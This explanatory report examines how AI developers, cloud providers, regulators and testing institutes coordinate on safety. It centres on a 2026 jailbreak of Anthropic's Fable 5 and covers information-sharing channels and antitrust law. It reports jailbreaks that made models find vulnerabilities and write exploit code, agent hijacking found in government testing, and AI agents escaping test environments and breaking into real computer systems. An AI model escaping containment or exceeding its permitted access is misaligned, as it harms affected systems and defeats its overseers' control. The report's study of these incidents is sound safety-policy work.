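# How AI developers, regulators and cloud providers decide shared safety questions together

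## The parties and the questions they must settle together

The company that trains an AI model makes most of the decisions about its safety. Some decisions are shared, because their results also depend on what other companies and governments choose. A developer that holds back a dangerous model achieves little if a rival sells an equally dangerous one the same week. If a developer repairs a flaw without telling anyone, the same flaw may remain in other developers' products. These are shared safety questions, and four types of party help decide them: frontier developers (also called labs), which train the most capable general-purpose models; cloud providers, which rent out the computing power for training and running models; regulators, which can make or enforce binding rules; and government testing institutes, which examine models but usually cannot compel or fine anyone.

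### A flaw in Fable 5

One dispute in June 2026 involved all four. On 9 June Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of security partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Within days researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbroken model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

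One question was whether the problem was specific to Fable 5 or common to the whole industry. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. These results need careful reading because Anthropic had a large stake in them. The bypass worked on Fable 5's filters, but Anthropic says the other models produced the same output without any bypass. An official worried about the output therefore had reason to look at every developer. An official worried about the bypass had reason to ask whether it would unlock something worse in Fable 5, which Anthropic says it did not.

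Some jailbreaks carry over from one model to another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them used simple techniques that anyone could look up to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which defeat safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four frontier models. This result is reason enough for all parties to take an interest in a flaw found in one model, and to test the other models before assuming that they share it.

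### What each party brings

Anthropic knew the model and could rerun the reported prompts, compare the results with other models and train a new filter. It says the filter now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It knew much less about the case against it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that it had worked out for itself which report probably led to the order. It also had a lot to lose. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May and that it had recently filed papers for a stock market listing.

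Cloud providers control the computing power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that a leading training run in 2030 could take tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of electricity, and he expected governance to concern only the five to ten biggest companies in the world. If he is right, whoever owns the data centres can slow a developer down by refusing to serve it, though this doesn't settle how well a provider can check what its customers are doing. As far as public accounts show, Amazon did not refuse service in June, because a research finding and the attention of senior officials were enough. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with the administration that week, according to the one unnamed source behind *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before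 US government’s crackdown*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

The regulator brings legal force. Officials first tried persuasion for nearly 24 hours, according to press accounts gathered in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, but a source close to Anthropic described a sudden demand to remove the model within 90 minutes. The Commerce Department then used export controls. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this use of the law an escalation. Legal force works quickly, but it is blunt, and the order covered British and Canadian researchers on Anthropic's own staff. The regulator also depends on others for technical facts and may not share facts of its own. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Anthropic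 disputed this and said that nobody in the White House had raised it with the company.

Testing institutes can assess a model without having a stake in selling it. The UK AI Security Institute helped probe Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found them extraordinarily strong, but this is Anthropic's summary of their opinion and should carry less weight than a published evaluation. A testing institute could lose access if developers stop cooperating, and it could lose credibility if it is too lenient with them.

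### Companies in several roles at once

The roles of developer and cloud provider overlap. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell cloud computing, build their own models and hold stakes in other developers. Google and Amazon have stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft has one in OpenAI. In November 2024, Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, put Amazon's total investment in Anthropic at $8 billion. At the time, Anthropic was also due to train future models on Amazon's chips. Both companies are members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which six large AI companies exchange safety information and draft common practices.

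Amazon had three roles when it spoke in June, each with a different motive. As a cloud provider it had customers to protect, as a developer it had a rival to embarrass, and as an investor it had strong reason to keep quiet. A company spokesperson pointed to the first role, telling Fortune that governments often consult "a leading cloud provider" about security risks. The size of Amazon's investment makes it harder to believe that the company spoke to embarrass a rival, but does not rule it out.

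Accounts differ even on the order of events. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon reportedly took the finding to Anthropic first. The Miami Herald (2026), which calls Amazon Anthropic's largest outside investor, says Amazon took it to the Commerce Department instead. A developer that hears first can prepare a fix before anyone else acts, rather than learning of the flaw and the penalty at the same time.

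Roles overlap in government as well. CAISI, which tests developers' models, is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls and can shut a model down.

### Delay if the others delay

No single party has authority over all the others. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that this makes AI safety a collective-action problem. Everyone benefits from caution, but the disadvantages fall on whoever slows down, so each party is tempted to leave caution to the others.

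Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model with the same dangerous capability, and two more months of work would make either model safe. Each developer can delay or release its model. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters for the basic point. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
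| **A releases** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B delays, A does better by delaying (4 against 3), since winning some customers early is not worth the danger. If B releases, A does better by releasing (2 against 0), since the danger exists anyway and delaying would only lose A business. B reasons the same way. There are two stable outcomes, both delaying and both releasing, and both developers prefer the first. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, because each will cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will.

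If A thinks that B will delay with probability *p*, delaying is worth 4*p* to A and releasing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Delaying is therefore the better choice for A when *p* is above two-thirds. Coordinating a delay is harder with more developers. If there are five, and a single release removes the benefit of delaying for everyone, A needs a two-thirds chance that all four others will delay. If their choices are independent, each must be a little over 90% likely to do so.

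If releasing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the first developer to market keeps the customers for years, each developer does better by releasing no matter what the other does. A gets 5 rather than 4 if B delays, and 2 rather than 0 if B releases, and the same holds for B. Both therefore release and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both delayed. Assurance doesn't solve this dilemma, because A still does better by releasing even if it believes B's promise to delay.

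The two problems therefore need different remedies. For an assurance problem, it may be enough to let each developer see what the others are doing, through a shared announcement, an inspector or a common release date. A dilemma requires a change in the payoffs, such as a fine on any developer that releases. With the numbers above, a fine between 1 and 2 points turns the dilemma into an assurance problem, and a fine of more than 2 makes delay the better choice whatever the other side does.

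Mengesha suggests that transparency, without legal commitment, may be enough to improve coordination substantially. On the payoffs above, that holds for delaying a release only if frontier developers face an assurance problem rather than a dilemma. His evidence is partly an analogy with climate policy. In laboratory games where players pay to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold, cooperation collapses when nobody knows where the threshold lies, even among players who want to cooperate. He attributes this to doubt about what the others will do. Uncertainty can also change the payoffs in the table. A developer unsure that the danger is near will value joint delay less, and if that value drops from 4 to below 3, the assurance problem becomes a dilemma.

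Anthropic allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This is in effect a written offer to keep the safeguards if others do the same. It is weak evidence that Anthropic would cooperate, since a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to make that offer.

Neither game fits a developer that simply believes its model is safe, and much of the June dispute was over that belief. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, reportedly arguing that the bypass was narrow. A guarantee that OpenAI would also withdraw GPT-5.5 would not have addressed that argument, because the two sides first needed to agree on how bad the flaw was.

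### Four kinds of shared question

It helps to sort shared questions into four kinds: exchanging information, agreeing on a standard, responding to an emergency, and slowing or withholding a model. These differ in how much each party must give up and how long the parties have to decide.

Exchanging information often fails, even though it looks the easiest. In May 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real computer systems during security tests. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that the testing supplier, Irregular, has since confirmed that all four companies' breaches were part of the same issue. OpenAI says that in its own incidents, the supposedly simulated environment had a live internet connection. Irregular told the developers in late July, and they disclosed the breaches separately over seven weeks, with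 Google last. For much of that time, it seemed to the public that several models had escaped independently, although the breaches had one supplier in common.

Contracts can also make it harder to share safety information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe reward programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic whose confidentiality terms leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second developer about a jailbreak that also works on its models. They also suspect that developers fear written reports because these could later be used as evidence of negligence.

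Agreeing on a standard takes longer. All the parties gain from having one, but they differ over which. After the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and in November the Frontier Model Forum published its own draft for comment until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the Forum's draft scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four criteria: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it serves, how easily an attacker can deploy it and how easily someone could discover it. The first criterion matters most. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score at or near zero on it, because older models could do the same work. With such a score, officials and Anthropic would have had something definite to argue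 about on 12 June. But Anthropic had proposed much the same four criteria in its post announcing Fable 5's return, and it was not a neutral judge of severity, because its model had just been offline over a jailbreak.

In an emergency the parties have only hours, which leaves no time to work out who decides. Mengesha worries that they will be having the necessary conversations for the first time, or without knowing how the others reason. Anthropic and the White House seem to have had both problems to some degree.

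Slowing or withholding a model costs the most, because the developer gives up revenue while rivals may keep theirs. The difference between a dilemma and an assurance problem also matters most here. The June order withheld two models, both from one developer, while GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 stayed on sale. If Anthropic's comparison is sound, withholding Fable 5 for 19 days did little to prevent access to that capability.

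Chinese developers, including the maker of Kimi K2.7, are missing from most of these arrangements. They have their own industry commitments, but none of them belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Some take part in other programmes. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which calls for responsibility to follow each party's actual control over models and their uses. Contributing to it does not commit those companies to anything, and a decision by the Forum's six members to hold back a capability would not bind them either.

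## How safety information passes between companies and governments

After Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak, press accounts say, the company reported it to Anthropic directly or to the Commerce Department. Amazon and Anthropic also both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have an agreement for sharing this kind of flaw. The Forum's channel is private, so Amazon could also have sent a warning through it without outsiders knowing.

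A company can share safety information through three main channels: the Forum, an agreement with a government testing institute, and direct contact with another developer. The channel it chooses determines who receives the information and what they may do with it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations, but does no lobbying. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, answers to an operating board of representatives from the member companies, whose fees fund the work. *Our purpose* describes the founders' plan for an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, but the Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the director and the operating board. If that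 description is complete, only the companies that share the information oversee how well the sharing works.

Chris Meserole told a US House subcommittee in June that the Forum had also allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). For membership, the Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so developers somewhat behind the leaders can qualify. Even so, Meserole listed the same six members in June, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was not among them.

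The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that the Forum had spent the previous year working with the members' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections, and had tried out some early notifications. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum helped alert researchers at the other companies.

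The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are exploitable flaws in a model, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt its training data. Threats are unauthorized attempts to access or manipulate a model, and information about them includes who is behind them and how they work. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously. This last category is the most commercially sensitive, because a developer that describes a dangerous new ability also shows its rivals how far its research has progressed.

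### One jailbreak, from discovery to repair

Suppose an engineer at Microsoft finds a prompt that makes several companies' models give detailed help with a biological weapon. The prompt fits the first category and concerns one of the national security risks that the Forum has chosen to focus on. A prompt that only made models insult their users probably would not meet both conditions. Because the agreement is voluntary, Microsoft could repair its own products without sharing the prompt.

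It is less clear what Microsoft would remove before sending the prompt. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, but it has not published a list of what members must leave out. Microsoft would probably remove training methods, customers' names, prices and release plans. Because the message has to include the prompt for the other companies to check their own models, it would be dangerous if it leaked.

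The other five members could receive it. Non-members such as xAI and Moonshot AI would not, even if the prompt worked on their models. In 2026 the Forum said it planned a trial of sharing with other frontier developers and was exploring what it could appropriately share with governments. A government therefore could not count on hearing about the prompt this way either.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which recipients may use what they learn, all related to safety or security. OpenAI, for example, could try the prompt on its own models, add it to an automated test, and set its monitoring to spot users who send it. It could also generate artificial examples from the prompt and train a model to refuse them. Telling Microsoft's customers about the flaw to win their business would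 fall outside the nine purposes.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols in the agreement's first year. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, meaning requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose.

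The published information doesn't show how well the arrangement works. The Forum hasn't released the text of the agreement, the number of items shared, which members contributed them or how long recipients took to act. It also hasn't said what happens to a member that misuses information or never offers any. Its statement in May that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" may well be true, but it included no example that others could check. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since anyone can use a published jailbreak. Yearly totals and typical repair times would reveal much less, and the totals would show how often the six companies exchange warnings.

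### Warnings about copied models

The most specific public account of sharing through the Forum concerns rivals copying the members' models. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies were using the Forum to help one another detect "adversarial distillation". This means training a model on a stronger model's answers in breach of the stronger model's terms of service. Bloomberg's own reporters wrote the story, citing people familiar with the matter. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) appeared a day later but relays Bloomberg's report, so it does not independently confirm the story.

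Meserole's testimony two months later is consistent with the April report but does not confirm it. He told Congress that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards, and he asked for clearer guidance on distillation when discussing what companies may lawfully share. The companies have a legitimate safety reason to cooperate, but they also have a commercial one, because a copied model takes customers from all three. The April report is therefore good evidence that rivals can exchange information quickly enough to be useful when they face a common competitor, but much weaker evidence that any of them would volunteer an embarrassing flaw in its own model.

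### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, which people often treat as one activity. Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions, with the aim of learning and preventing harm. Incident reporting happens within a set period after an event and runs one way, usually from a company to an authority that oversees the industry. Incident response happens in real time to contain and repair the damage, and who informs whom depends on the case.

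In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's computers. In a case like this, response would mean cutting off the agents' access and working with the other company. Reporting would mean formally notifying a regulator. Sharing would mean explaining to other developers how the agents got out, so that they can check their own test systems. A company could do any one of these well and still fail at the others. For instance, a prompt report to a regulator does not stop the agents unless somebody at the regulator or the company is ready to act on it.

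The Frontier Model Forum wants formal reporting to apply only to precisely defined incidents, with near misses and early warning signs reported through voluntary channels. It argues that vague rules would bury serious cases under trivial ones and lead companies to report different things. It also warns against deadlines that force a company to state the cause of an incident before finding it. The Forum's members would have to file these reports, so they gain from narrow rules and longer deadlines. A regulator can address the concern about deadlines fairly easily by asking for a short notice at once and an analysis later. How to handle near misses is harder to settle. Companies will be more candid about them if no penalty can follow, but a regulator that hears only of completed disasters will notice patterns late. The Forum told a workshop in May that it takes no part in mandatory reporting,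 so regulators cannot rely on it to supply the missing information about near misses.

### What testing institutes receive

A testing institute can get access to the model itself rather than a description of one flaw. In the United States, five developers had announced agreements with CAISI by May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. Amazon and Meta were not among the five, though they are members of the Forum.

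*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, sets out the main terms. CAISI can test models before and after release, and by May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. If a model refuses every request, testers learn that its safeguards work against the prompts they tried, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

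OpenAI has worked with the UK AI Security Institute in a similar way. CyberScoop reports that between May and August 2025 the company gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to the models that monitor for misuse. The institute's researchers used these to look for ways to get help with biological weapons from GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI would be very unlikely to share all of this with a competitor such as Google.

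OpenAI says that its work with the US and British institutes led to stronger safeguards, and that they exchanged information quickly to fix the vulnerabilities they found. In an example of what such testing can find, CyberScoop reports that researchers combined software vulnerabilities with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's AI agent in half of their attempts. This is better evidence that such testing is useful than the Forum has published, because it describes a particular flaw and how often the attack worked.

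Developers still take a risk by working with CAISI, because it belongs to the department that imposed the June controls and other agencies can take part in its testing. Public accounts trace the June order to Amazon's finding, not to anything CAISI learned in its tests. But NIST's announcement names no safeguard that would stop a later order from drawing on those tests. It also doesn't specify what a developer must do after a bad result, though the phrase "voluntary product improvements" suggests that the developer decides.

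### When two developers test each other

In early summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct exchange, in which each ran its in-house safety tests on models the other had already released. Both published their findings on 27 August. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

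*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. The researchers looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help people do harm. They also tested whether a model could undermine safety tests and human oversight. They used simulated situations and switched off some safeguards that operate outside the model, so the results are better evidence of how the models tended to behave than of how risky the finished products were.

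The Decoder calls the results mixed. Anthropic found that o3, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering), was better aligned than Anthropic's own models. It found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse. According to VentureBeat, both companies found that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models were more open to misuse. The o3 result makes the exercise more credible because Anthropic gained nothing commercially by reporting that a rival's model did better than its own.

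The exercise was slow compared with the pace of model releases. OpenAI (2025) noted in its half of the findings that it had since launched GPT-5, so readers were learning about weaknesses in models that already had a successor. The exercise also depended on goodwill between two companies then in dispute. According to SQ Magazine, a small technology site, Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service.

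In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed putting mutual testing into a binding contract. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks on 21 September. *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, says the companies and their lawyers had discussed the agreement earlier in the year. Each company would have accessed the other's commercial models through an API, the interface paying customers' software uses to send requests to a model. The agreement would have excluded unreleased models, and neither company would have kept the other's data.

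Reports disagree about whether the talks then continued. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes them as ongoing, and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, adds that nobody had presented the deal as complete. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, says the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", but he takes this from another outlet's summary of the reporting. The word "neared" in The Information's headline fits talks that had stopped better than talks still under way. All these accounts support the conclusion that the companies got as far as discussing contract terms and that nobody had reported a signed deal by late September.

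Even under a signed deal, testing would have come too late to affect a release, because the testers would have seen only models already on sale. The deal would mainly have given them permission to probe a rival's model. A developer that does this through an ordinary customer account may break the terms of service and lose access, and a contract could remove that risk.

OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies plan to start a new standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. If they do, it will overlap with the Forum's work on common practices, and the Forum's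 other three members may hear about some things later than these three.

### The channels compared

| Channel | Parties | Confidentiality | Speed | What they can share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six companies | Private to members, for nine permitted uses | Sharing is continuous, but the Forum publishes no response times | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern |
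| Agreements with testing institutes | One developer and one institute in each; CAISI had five partners by May 2026 | Private, with classified testing possible at CAISI; other US agencies may take part | Can start before release; OpenAI describes quick exchanges over flaws | Unreleased models, models without safeguards, internal tools and policies |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Two developers | Both published their findings | Roughly two to three months from agreement to publication | Released models, with some outside safeguards off |
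| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 plan | Two developers | Neither would keep the other's data | No signed deal reported by late September 2026 | Commercial models through an API |

The institutes get the deepest access, but each agreement covers only one developer. If CAISI finds a jailbreak in an OpenAI model, the published terms don't require it to warn Anthropic. The Forum can reach six companies with one message, but it passes on only what a member volunteers. A careful company would share the prompt in the Microsoft example through both channels, because the Forum's members can repair their own models and CAISI can check whether the repairs work.

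### Why companies hold information back

The Forum's brief lists three fears that quickly reduce the value of sharing: being penalized by a regulator, giving a competitor an advantage and being sued. Different terms address each fear.

A company will be wary of sharing information in confidence if doing so can trigger a duty to report. The Forum therefore advises lawmakers to keep confidential sharing separate from required reporting. Meserole also asked Congress to clarify when the government might have to disclose information a company gave it voluntarily. These protections should cover the sharing and not the incident itself. Otherwise a developer could tell its rivals about a serious failure and then claim it no longer had to tell the regulator.

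Companies worry about sharing safety information with competitors because a good description of a model's weaknesses also shows how to exploit them. A rival that tests a model also collects thousands of its answers, which it could use to train its own model, a practice called distillation. Companies can address this by limiting how the data is used and promising to delete it, and OpenAI and Anthropic included a promise to delete data in their 2026 plan. However, the company that gives the data can't easily check whether the other side has kept to either term. Companies also worry that talking to competitors may be unlawful. OpenAI says it needs no exemption from competition law to coordinate on safety, while Meserole asked for clearer guidance and two senators have proposed a narrow exemption.

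Companies fear that warnings from rivals, like other written reports, could become evidence in court. According to Ehsan, Elon Musk, who has himself suggested cross-testing, said the liability "would be enormous" for a company that released a model after a rival had raised the alarm. That liability partly supports the case for cross-testing because it gives the company a strong reason to fix the flaw, but it also gives the company a reason never to ask for the warning. A safe harbour, a legal rule that protects specified conduct from liability when stated conditions are met, could cover sending and receiving warnings. If it also covered ignoring them, it would remove the pressure to fix flaws. Ehsan prefers to require testing for every company, so that none can avoid a written record by staying out.

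A simple model with invented numbers shows what such terms can achieve. Suppose that each of the Forum's six members finds one flaw a year, and that reporting it loses the finder *c* and gains each of the other five 1. If everyone reports, each member gains 5 − *c* a year. A member that stays silent while the others report gains the full 5, so it does better in any single year by not reporting.

Now suppose the others notice the silence and exclude that member from the next year on. If the exchange has a chance *q* of surviving from each year to the next, a member that always reports can expect (5 − *c*)/(1 − *q*) in total, while one that stays silent gets 5 and then nothing. Reporting is the better choice when *q* is greater than *c*/5. If the burden of reporting, *c*, is 3, members must think the exchange is more than 60% likely to survive each year. If better legal terms reduce that burden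 to 1, the threshold falls to 20%.

This model relies on the doubtful assumption that the others will notice when a company withholds information. A company that has found a flaw and said nothing looks the same as one that has found none, even with a confidentiality clause in place, so someone else would have to be able to tell the difference. CAISI might be able to if it found the same flaw in two developers' models and asked when each had learned of it. The evaluators that OpenAI agreed to admit in November might also be able to, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says they will have access to some of the company's monitoring systems and can talk to its researchers.

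## What competition law allows competitors to agree

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, stops rivals from making agreements that benefit them at their customers' expense. A joint delay can look like such an agreement. Developers A and B in the earlier example both gain from delaying together, and the same payoffs could describe two manufacturers that agree to cut production so that prices rise. The difference is that customers get nothing in return for a higher price, whereas a delay that makes a model safe protects them. But both agreements commit rivals to supply less, or later, than they would under competition. Motives can also be mixed, because training is expensive and a joint delay would save developers money even if they agreed to it out of fear.

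### What the two laws prohibit

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts judge agreements between competitors by one of two main standards. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are usually illegal per se, which means that a court condemns them without examining their effects or considering justifications. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

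The rule of reason leaves less room for safety arguments than its name suggests, because courts count only benefits to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding among members by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. The case is only an analogy for AI, since the engineers had banned price bids for all kinds of work, while AI developers might agree to hold back a single model that had failed a test.

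In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include limiting "production, markets, technical development, or investment", and a joint training pause fits that description fairly well. Rivals may engage in a concerted practice without reaching an agreement, for example by telling each other their release plans and then competing less hard.

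Article 101 also exempts agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit, every restriction must be indispensable, and the companies must not be able to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question. Developers could therefore argue that a safer model is technical progress, which a US court applying the per se rule would not consider. They would have to prove all four conditions, though, and the last would be difficult if every leading developer had joined.

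### Four agreements

Of the four agreements, sharing a jailbreak is the most certain to be lawful. Microsoft's engineer, who found one in the earlier example, could send it to five rivals at little legal risk because the message restricts nobody's output. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share the enforcement of antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares the sharing of model vulnerabilities to this. The risk is in what else Microsoft tells its rivals. If it adds that repairs will delay its next model by six weeks, they learn a release date and can take their time with their own models. In April 2026 the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, declined to comment on the cooperation between OpenAI, Google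 and Anthropic against model copying, but called it "something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

Adopting a common test is probably lawful too, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The main risk is that the test shuts out other companies. Suppose the leading developers design a test that needs data only they have, and large customers then refuse to buy any model that has not passed it. A smaller developer could claim that its rivals had used safety to keep it out of the market. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter post from aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when its competitors' models can clear it. The developers could reduce this risk by publishing the test and letting other companies help write it. Their legal position is less certain if passing becomes a condition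 of sale.

A refusal to release models above a risk threshold is lawful if each developer decides alone. A violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), which Felstead cites, parallel behaviour isn't enough. If five developers promise one another to hold back any model above the threshold, they have agreed to restrict output. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests could give them an arguable case for the rule of reason, by analogy with industries that cannot offer a product unless rivals agree on something. College football is the standard example. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised games because teams need common rules to play, though the NCAA still lost the case.

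Sharing an auditor can also create antitrust risk. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a July decision reviving claims that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates through shared software. The judges gave weight to the allegation that each hotel knew its rivals were also supplying private data. Developers could face a similar claim if they all send private test results to one auditor and all stop when it tells them to. Another appeals court rejected a similar case against Las Vegas hotels in 2025, so it is hard to predict how a court would treat an agreed release threshold.

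An agreement to pause training together carries the most risk because it stops research as well as sales, possibly including work on models that have failed no test. Felstead sees a considerable risk that courts would treat it as per se illegal. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* goes further, saying that a safety justification would be unlikely to save an agreement that a court considered a bare restriction of output. But no court has ruled on an AI pause, and Felstead notes that judges sometimes avoid the per se rule for unfamiliar arrangements.

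Felstead compares four versions of coordinated pausing, in which one developer's failed safety test leads the others to stop too. The antitrust risk depends largely on who decides on the pause. If each developer stops voluntarily under public pressure, the pause raises little antitrust concern. A contract to stop is the riskiest version, and separate contracts with a shared auditor are somewhat easier to defend. If a law requires developers to stop, they do not break antitrust law by obeying it.

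### Felstead's remedies

One of Felstead's proposals builds on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason when they judge companies' conduct in carrying out a joint research contract. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC of the venture, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount. The companies may also recover their legal fees if they win. Felstead thinks much joint safety testing already qualifies. The Act doesn't protect agreements that restrict the supply of products, so he would add an exception for safety pauses agreed through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

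The Act also requires courts to apply the rule of reason to organisations that develop standards, but its definition of these organisations requires openness and a balance of interests, and excludes the companies that take part in them. The standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan might therefore qualify without the three companies qualifying.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much a notification saves by reducing triple damages to single damages. Suppose customers claim $100 million and have a 10% chance of winning, and the defence costs $15 million whatever the outcome. Notification cuts the companies' expected cost from $45 million to $25 million. If the customers have only a 1% chance, it cuts the expected cost from $18 million to $16 million. When the legal risk is as low as it is for sharing a jailbreak, most of the expected cost is the defence itself. An outright exemption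 helps more in such cases because a court can dismiss the claim early.

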